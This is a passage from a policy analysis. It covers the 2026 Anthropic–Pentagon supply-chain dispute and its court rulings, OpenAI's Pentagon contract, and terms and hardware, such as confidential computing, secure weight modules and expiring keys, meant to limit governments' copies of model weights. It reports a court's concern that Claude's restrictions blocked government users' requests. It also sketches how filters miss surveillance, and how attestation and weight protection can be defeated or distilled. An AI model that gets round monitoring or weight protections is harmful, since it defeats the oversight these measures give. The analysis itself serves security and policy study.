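On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had denied the company a chance to respond. Lin also found that Anthropic didn't fit the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, which Lin read as covering covert sabotage, not open disagreement about contract terms. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

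In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief for the government in a parallel case before a federal appeals court in Washington. That case concerned a separate designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief was a different legal authority from the one before Lin.

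The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a financial loss to one company against having judges manage how the military gets vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the proceedings, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at the May hearing, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

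On September 25, the same two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The risks covered by the 2018 law include sabotage and attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, even without a bad motive, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court.

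The majority was also concerned about the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which it said had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It rejected the claim of retaliation and found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. Lin had found that the same events were punishment for speech. The two courts therefore disagreed about the government's motive, and they also applied different laws.

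Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing, according to CCIA, that Congress wrote the law to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

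On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. By November 20, the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. For now, Anthropic can sell to civilian agencies but not to the Pentagon.

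If the September ruling stands, it could matter more to developers than who holds the weights. A developer that insists on limits would risk exclusion from the military's whole supply chain, including products that other contractors build with its model. The ruling might also encourage some deliveries. If a developer is a supply-chain risk because it can enforce restrictions, it could reduce that risk by giving the Pentagon readable weights and permission to retrain them. But the developer could instead keep the weights and train a version with fewer refusals, which would probably be easier for both sides.

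### OpenAI's February agreement

Hours after Anthropic's deadline passed, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, according to The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI accepted a clause allowing "all lawful purposes" but said it had kept three red lines: the Pentagon would not use OpenAI's models to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system.

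OpenAI argued on February 28 that its red lines were easier to enforce than Anthropic's because it would keep the models in the cloud, run its own filters and involve staff with security clearances. It could also terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke it. In principle, OpenAI could therefore detect a forbidden use, block it and perhaps end the service, which Anthropic lacked the means to do.

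This reasoning is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI did at Los Alamos nine months earlier. If cloud hosting makes OpenAI's limits enforceable, then its limits on o3, which runs on the laboratory's own closed network, are harder to enforce. OpenAI may have considered a few weapons scientists less risky than the entire military. Even so, its next major classified agreement gave the customer less custody than the first had, whereas one would expect more if the delivery had made OpenAI less reluctant to hand over weights.

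The published wording of the contract is weaker than the red lines. One sentence bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI responded that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes wouldn't loosen it. But the published passages give a date for only one of them, a 2023 Pentagon directive, and cite it for testing requirements. The unpublished parts may contain a general clause that fixes the others.

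The wording on surveillance improved within days. OpenAI first published a ban on "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing legal authorities. On March 2 it announced an addition that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, a practice Amodei had warned about. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for surveillance that the Pentagon could describe as a by-product of something else. The Pentagon also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use the service. OpenAI probably had some leverage, since the Pentagon had just broken with the only supplier reported to have a frontier model on its classified systems.

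OpenAI's technical safeguards seem better suited to restricting weapons than surveillance. Keeping the models in the cloud prevents their use in a drone that has to work without a connection. A connected system could still use a hosted model to pick targets, and OpenAI would have to rely on its filters and the contract to prevent that.

Surveillance is harder to detect because the individual requests can look ordinary. An analyst might ask a model to match two lists of names or summarise someone's travel. A filter that checks only these requests can't easily distinguish a legitimate investigation from a program that covers millions of people. The New York Times concluded that technical guardrails could not prevent mass surveillance, noting that current ones don't always work as designed. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo, according to the U.S. District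 Court for the Northern District of California. He had an obvious reason to disparage a competitor that had just taken his customer, but filters do have this weakness.

OpenAI's cleared employees might notice a large surveillance program that a filter would miss, but they presumably couldn't describe classified details to executives who lack clearances. Whoever decides whether to end the contract might therefore know little about the violation. The executives would also remember what happened to Anthropic, and the right to terminate is less useful to OpenAI if the government can retaliate against the rest of its business.

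The contracts released to The Intercept don't settle the matter, because the government blacked out the section on oversight. Biddle reported that OpenAI and the government signed a document on February 6 agreeing to an expanded contract, but OpenAI denies that the final version included the request for "minimal refusal rates". None of the released documents is labeled a draft, and The Intercept had asked only for final ones. Still, February 6 is three weeks before OpenAI reached the agreement it described publicly, so the documents may not contain that agreement's final terms.

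If OpenAI had accepted fewer refusals, that alone wouldn't disprove its claim, because it could still have run separate filters. OpenAI's limits are probably more enforceable than Anthropic's were, especially against weapons that would have to carry their own copy of the model. OpenAI says it can "independently verify" compliance, but this is unproven without evidence about what it can see on the classified system.

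### How much leverage did Anthropic keep?

Anthropic had no technical way to turn Claude off, but its most obvious leverage was to refuse to support Claude or supply new versions during the transition, when the Pentagon most needed help. It never tried this, and had promised to keep supplying the military before the Pentagon designated it a risk. The president's threats may have made a refusal too dangerous anyway. The dispute therefore suggests why a developer might not withhold support, but it doesn't show how much a developer could gain by doing so.

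The next model gave Anthropic more leverage. In April it announced Mythos, and the government wanted access even though it had banned Anthropic's products. Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials on April 17. Around the same time, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it. The NSA is part of the department that had just excluded Anthropic. A copy of an older Claude wouldn't have given these agencies what they wanted.

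Even with Mythos, however, Anthropic didn't win its two limits. The Pentagon kept fighting in court and replacing Claude. In May it signed agreements with other suppliers, and DW noted that these left out Anthropic because of the dispute. Michael said on about September 10 that roughly 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude. The March memo's 180-day deadline had passed on September 1, though Lin's preliminary injunction had suspended some of the government's orders in the meantime. The Pentagon could replace Claude, though doing so was slow and probably expensive.

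In the earlier example's terms, the Pentagon had a fairly high B. It could already run Claude without Anthropic's cooperation, so a copy of the weights would have added little to its position. It won mainly because OpenAI and others offered good enough models on terms it would accept. If Claude had been far ahead of its rivals, the Pentagon would have found it much harder to give up, and Hegseth might have used the Defense Production Act to try to force Anthropic to cooperate. Even if the government had held the old models, it would still have needed that cooperation to get new ones.

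A single case can't cleanly separate the effect of custody from that of competition, especially when the customer can also punish its supplier. A better test would be a dispute in which a government held a model's weights, had no good alternative and wanted to break the licence. No such dispute is publicly known. The custody arrangement at Los Alamos comes closest, but OpenAI and the laboratory don't appear to have disagreed.

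### Does the next customer gain leverage too?

The leverage a customer gets from holding a copy of the weights doesn't directly help other customers. If OpenAI fell out with Los Alamos, the laboratory could keep running o3, but OpenAI could still cut off a bank that rents its model. The bank's bargaining position depends on its own alternatives, which are the same whether or not Los Alamos has a copy.

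Much of the Pentagon's power is also unique to the US government. A bank can't invoke the Defense Production Act or label a developer a threat to national security. An allied government can exclude an American developer from its contracts, but those are usually worth less, and it can't easily compel a company in California to hand over anything.

Contract terms can spread more easily than leverage. Hegseth's January order made "any lawful use" the standard for everyone who sells AI services to the Pentagon, and OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer its own terms to all AI companies. In both cases the terms spread among one customer's suppliers. To get the same terms, other customers would need to know what the Pentagon got and be able to insist on it. Much of what the Pentagon got is secret, and permission for any lawful use doesn't include a right to hold the weights.

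A developer that loses leverage over one customer may also be more careful with the next. Mining companies that had seen governments seize mines began to ask other countries for stronger guarantees before investing. An AI developer could likewise ask for more money or tighter terms, or refuse to deliver at all. Anthropic's experience gives it little reason to think a government will respect a limit that exists only in a contract.

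The lawsuit may have reduced demand for copies of the weights in another way. Anthropic had to explain publicly that a customer in an isolated cloud can already run Claude without the developer being able to monitor it or switch it off. A foreign ministry or a bank worried mainly about developer interference could ask for the same arrangement instead of the weights. It would still depend on the cloud company, and on the US government if that company is American.

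## What terms could keep one government's delivery from becoming general practice?

A developer can attach conditions to a delivery that make it harder for the next customer to demand the same, and a state can do this through export law or procurement rules. Most of these conditions require the receiving government to give something up. OpenAI and Los Alamos have kept their licence secret, so it may already include some of these conditions.

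### Who qualifies

The simplest way to refuse a customer who wants what Los Alamos got is to point to published requirements that Los Alamos meets and the customer doesn't. Requiring a high minimum level of security and a mission that the customer can't carry out in an isolated cloud would exclude almost everyone. A bank would probably fail both requirements. An intelligence agency might meet the security requirement but fail the other if a cloud company already hosts its secrets. The cloud requirement would also get stricter without anyone rewriting it, because cloud companies keep getting more sites approved for secret work.

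Published criteria for delivering weights mainly block other customers' claims to equal treatment. They also make deliveries slower to become routine, because an official who arrives after the fifth delivery can still look up why the developer made the first. They burden the receiving government, which has to let somebody test its site and explain, at least to cleared staff at the developer, why no cloud service would meet its needs.

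Gekker and colleagues report that companies can generally buy simulated attacks at the level of criminal groups and of some leading hacking organisations, though often at a high price. No commercial service can fully imitate the most capable states. A developer that required SL5, the top of RAND's scale, would therefore have trouble confirming through testing that any customer had reached it, so SL4 would be a more practical requirement.

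No developer is known to have published criteria like these. The US government came closer with an export rule in January 2025, which it never enforced. The rule would have allowed companies to store the most advanced American weights abroad only under "stringent security conditions", according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

### What the customer gets, and for how long

A ban on onward transfer, which is routine in software licences, forbids the customer from passing the weights to anyone else, so the developer decides on each new recipient. Under such a ban, Los Alamos could let scientists at Livermore and Sandia use its machine, as it does now, but it couldn't send them a copy of the weights or share a retrained version with British weapons designers. The ban only restrains customers who mean to comply, and it wouldn't have stopped a careless or disloyal employee from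 leaking Mistral's model in 2024.

Delivering an older model limits what the next customer can ask for. It also makes competition less likely to spread the practice to newer models, because a rival can make an equally good offer by matching the old one. A developer could use the same threshold as the January 2025 rule, which exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A thief would gain little from a model below that threshold, but most customers would have little use for it because they could download a better one. The exception is a customer that won't use Chinese open models, which is probably true of an American weapons laboratory.

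This term is a much smaller disadvantage for a physicist studying plutonium than for someone defending a network. No closed developer is known to have adopted it as a safeguard. Google offers its cheaper Flash models for on-premises use, but apparently for commercial reasons. A developer could also supply a model trained for one kind of work. Other customers would have less reason to want it, but Los Alamos already builds such models itself.

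An end date makes it harder for a delivery to become general practice, because someone has to decide again whether the customer should have a copy. But the government would lose much of the continuity that made the copy attractive, and it might have to destroy versions it had paid to retrain. OpenAI's standard terms already require customers to delete software installed on their own systems when a contract ends. A delivery contract could also require witnesses to the deletion, though they couldn't rule out a hidden copy. No witnessed deletion of a frontier model's weights is publicly known.

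Large buyers sometimes ask for a promise that nobody else will get better terms. If OpenAI made that promise to three allied laboratories and then let a fourth keep its copy for ten years instead of three, the other three could demand ten years as well. Without the clause, they could argue for equal treatment but would have no legal right to it, so a developer that wants to contain a precedent should leave it out. The first customer loses very little by this. Whether the Los Alamos licence contains such a promise isn't public.

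None of these terms binds other developers. If OpenAI insists on an old model and a three-year limit, a ministry can ask Google or Mistral for better terms.

### Running weights that the operator can't read

A developer can also rely on hardware. Confidential computing runs a model inside a protected area of the processor that the rest of the machine can't look into. In simplified form, it works like this:

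1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each chip and publishes the information that others need to check its signatures.
2. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the customer, who can copy it but can't read it.
3. When the machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software in the protected area. It signs the fingerprint together with a random number that the developer has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old answer. This is remote attestation, or proof of what software is running.
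4. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. If someone has changed the program so that it saves the weights to a disk, the fingerprints won't match.
5. If they do match, the developer sends the key to the weights, encrypted so that only that protected area can open it.
6. The protected area decrypts the weights, runs the model and passes out only the answers.

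If a government receives a sealed copy of the model, an administrator can unplug the machine but can't read the weights or remove the model's refusals. Retraining is possible only if the approved software allows it. The next customer can then cite this delivery as a precedent only for a sealed copy. The government gives up the main advantage of readable weights, and its technicians find it harder to investigate faults because they can't inspect the protected area.

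Companies are already developing this for their own clouds. Gekker and colleagues describe joint work by Microsoft and OpenAI on the Azure cloud, and by Amazon and Anthropic on AWS. Google's on-premises Gemini is the closest commercial product for a customer's own building.

The seal has weaknesses beyond its lack of protection against physical attack. Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips rely on a protected area in a separate, conventional processor to isolate their memory and verify code, according to Thiergart and colleagues, so an attacker who defeats that processor may also get past the AI chip's defences. Current designs also don't stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to leak data. Gekker and colleagues note that even the most advanced systems rely on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights.

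### Secure weight modules

Gekker and colleagues propose replacing all those components with a single secure weight module, which would store the weights and do all the computing inside a tamper-resistant case. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions that an attacker could use to copy the weights. One part of its memory would hold the weights, and another the prompts and answers. Fixed circuits between the two would keep the weights from moving into the second part, and a separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything unexpected. If someone tried to open the case, the module would erase its secrets.

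Banks and governments already protect encryption keys with similar devices, but those contain fairly simple chips. A weight module would need something close to a full AI processor and should ideally slow the model by no more than about 10%. Leading firms estimate that developing tamper resistance good enough to withstand a powerful state will take 18 months to four years. The complete module is probably several years away, so nobody could have used one at Los Alamos, and a developer negotiating a delivery today can't count on one.

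Even a perfect module would leak some information about the model through its answers. A customer could ask a huge number of questions and train a second model on the replies, a technique called distillation. A hosting company can watch for this, but nobody outside an air-gapped laboratory would see the questions asked there. So the module itself would have to limit distillation by giving less detailed answers, adding a little noise or detecting suspicious patterns of questions. Gekker and colleagues regard this as an open research problem.

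### Taking back permission across an air gap

On a connected machine, a developer can revoke a model by refusing to send the key the next time the machine starts. It can also refuse if researchers discover a flaw in the chip and the customer hasn't fixed it. An air-gapped machine can't contact the developer, so somebody has to carry the attestation out and the key in. Security officers would want to examine anything that leaves a classified network, even a short signed file.

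If the developer supplies a permanent key, it can never revoke the model. If the key expires, a courier would have to bring a new one before each expiry, and the hardware would need its own tamper-proof clock so that an administrator couldn't set the date back.

An expiring key also gives the developer a slow kill switch, which is what the Pentagon feared from Anthropic. If each key lasts 180 days and a dispute begins at a random time, the government would have 90 days left on average, and sometimes only a few. The Pentagon needed more than six months to move most of its classified work off Claude. A government that accepted such a key would have the model in its own building but still depend on the developer's willingness to renew the key. A longer-lasting key would protect the government's access for longer, but it would also keep a stolen machine usable for longer.

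### Safer copies could mean more copies

Improving the seal also gives the developer less reason to refuse later customers. In the earlier illustration, those customers had to offer more than $205 million, $200 million of it to cover the loss the developer feared. If a better seal cut that loss to $50 million, the threshold would fall to $55 million, and a customer offering $100 million would get a copy.

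More copies could raise the total risk of theft even though each copy is safer. If a readable copy has a 2% yearly risk of theft and a sealed one has 0.5%, four sealed copies are about as risky as one readable copy, and ten have a combined yearly risk of about 4.9%.

Supporters of confidential computing expect it to put model weights in the custody of more organizations. Gekker and colleagues list new places where it would let developers run closed models, including companies' own servers and equipment at internet providers. They also say that a few early customers already require the technology.

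Sealing still clearly helps if the customer would otherwise have received a readable copy, from the same developer or a less careful one. It does the most harm where only fear of theft was stopping a delivery. A developer that refuses because it wants to keep monitoring its model or selling hosted access would have less reason to change its mind.

### Export law, from control to repeal

A legal requirement has an advantage over a contract term because it also applies to a developer's American rivals. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration imposed the first export restrictions on model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The restrictions covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The rule divided countries into tiers. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes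 that 18 close allies, including Britain and Australia, faced almost no limits on buying advanced chips.

Companies were to start complying with the rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and was rescinding it. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the department had only announced the rescission. The rule was still legally in effect. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters of weights to keep checking their transactions against it, since the government has five years to bring a case.

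The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency in charge of export controls, officially repealed the rule on November 19, 2026, as part of a new rule on chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The change deleted the control category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The repeal has already taken effect, though the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

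The department can still block a particular delivery by sending the company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. It sent Anthropic one in June 2026. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly says that giving a foreigner access to the weights probably counts as releasing technology, but doubts that answering a foreigner's prompts does. An order against sending weights abroad would therefore have a stronger legal basis than the June order against hosted access.

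It would still need a suitable legal basis. The June letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, which would be an odd reason to stop a delivery to Britain. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, which might fit better.

### Does a licence requirement help a developer say no?

A developer that needs an export licence can tell a foreign ministry that the decision is Washington's. This lets the developer reject the argument about equal treatment without insulting the customer. The licence requirement also weakens competition, because other American developers face it too. The US government loses little, since its own laboratories don't need export licences, but an ally becomes less certain of its supply.

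A developer's excuse for refusing a delivery abroad is only as strong as the export rule behind it. Between May 2025 and November 2026, a cautious lawyer could say that such a delivery might need a licence, but the customer could answer that nobody was enforcing the rule. Since November 2026, the developer can't point to any listed control on weights. It can only say that Commerce might send a letter, which is a less convincing reason to refuse because Commerce might equally well approve.

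A working licence system could also make further deliveries more likely. If the department granted a licence for one ally's laboratory, the developer could no longer cite the law as a reason to refuse a similar ally. Official approval might reassure the next customer more than a private contract would. The Trump administration wants allies to buy American AI, so it might press a reluctant developer to apply for a licence.

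A court could also weaken a licence requirement by ruling that weights are protected speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether the Constitution protects them. Such a challenge would more likely come from a developer that wanted to publish its weights than from one that wanted a reason to refuse customers.

Export law barely restricts an American bank that wants a copy of the weights for its data centre in New Jersey, because nothing leaves the country. If weights were controlled, the bank might need a licence before letting a foreign employee handle the file, since the law treats releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but it could assign the job to Americans instead. According to Faegre Drinker, the January 2025 rule also included a warning to cloud companies in the United States to be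 careful when training a model for a foreign company's American subsidiary and handing over the weights. Neither the licence requirement nor the warning would stop an American company from buying a copy for itself.

### What the defence acts require

Congress has come closest to setting domestic security rules for weights in its annual defence authorisation acts. Section 1512, one of two relevant sections in the fiscal year 2026 act signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to write a security policy for its AI systems within 180 days and report to Congress by August 31, 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

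Section 1513 is more useful as a model for delivery criteria. Its text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), explicitly covers model weights and requires the Pentagon to match security to the harm that theft or tampering could do. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's most sensitive computers. The Pentagon must write these requirements into its procurement rules for companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it. It must also weigh their benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down.

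The framework sets conditions for guarding the weights but doesn't limit who may have them. It also doesn't bind Los Alamos, which belongs to the Energy Department. A defence contractor that met the strictest requirements might cite its approval when asking for a copy, and a developer that had refused on security grounds would then need another reason to refuse. The section sets a deadline only for a progress update, which was due in June 2026, and not for the framework itself.

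The bill for fiscal year 2027 put more emphasis on speed, at least in the subcommittee text of May 2026. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* proposed a framework for quickly approving and deploying AI models on Pentagon platforms, and a program for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities. In the committee's summary, neither provision limits who may hold weights. Faster approval could make deliveries easier, but it would also make hosted models more attractive.

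### A close ally asks

If Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory asked OpenAI for the terms given to Los Alamos, it could say that its staff have security clearances, that its data can't leave the site and that Britain and the United States have shared nuclear weapons information since 1958.

Without published criteria, OpenAI has to decide whether it trusts the British laboratory. A refusal suggests that it doesn't, and the British government may complain to the White House. If OpenAI agrees, nobody else knows which of the laboratory's arguments persuaded it. A French weapons laboratory can then argue that it does similar work, an Australian intelligence agency that its government is a close ally of Washington, and a defence contractor that it has guards and cleared staff.

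Suppose OpenAI had published its criteria for delivering weights when it delivered o3. Independent testers would have to judge the site secure at SL4, and the customer would need to have essential data that its government won't allow in any available cloud. Every customer would get a sealed model at least a year old, for three years, with no right to pass it on.

| Customer | Without criteria | With criteria |
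|---|---|---|
| British nuclear weapons laboratory | Depends on trust and political pressure | Yes, if it passes the security test |
| French nuclear weapons laboratory | Awkward to refuse once Britain has a copy | Yes, if it passes the same test |
| British intelligence agency | Hard to refuse once the laboratory has a copy | Probably no, because AWS already hosts its secret material |
| British civilian ministry | Could cite the laboratory and the agency | No, because a cloud can handle its data |
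| British bank | OpenAI can refuse without giving a reason | No, for the same reason as the ministry |

The criteria make delivery to the British laboratory more likely, because OpenAI would have to break its own published rule to refuse a site that passed. The French laboratory also qualifies, which OpenAI might not have wanted. OpenAI could also require the customer's country to already have a broad agreement to share nuclear weapons information with the United States. Britain has one and France doesn't, so this would exclude France without OpenAI having to judge its security.

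The criteria help most after the first one or two allies have received the weights. Without them, the agency can cite the laboratory's copy as a precedent, and the ministry can then cite the agency's. The criteria require the agency to show that its own cloud is inadequate, and a nearby laboratory's copy doesn't help it do that.

If Los Alamos received readable weights for a current model with no end date, the British laboratory would get less than it asked for and might object to being given an older, sealed model. OpenAI could answer convincingly only if Los Alamos had accepted the same limits. Criteria written after the first delivery look like an excuse, so OpenAI would have to apply them to Los Alamos too, starting with the model that replaces o3.
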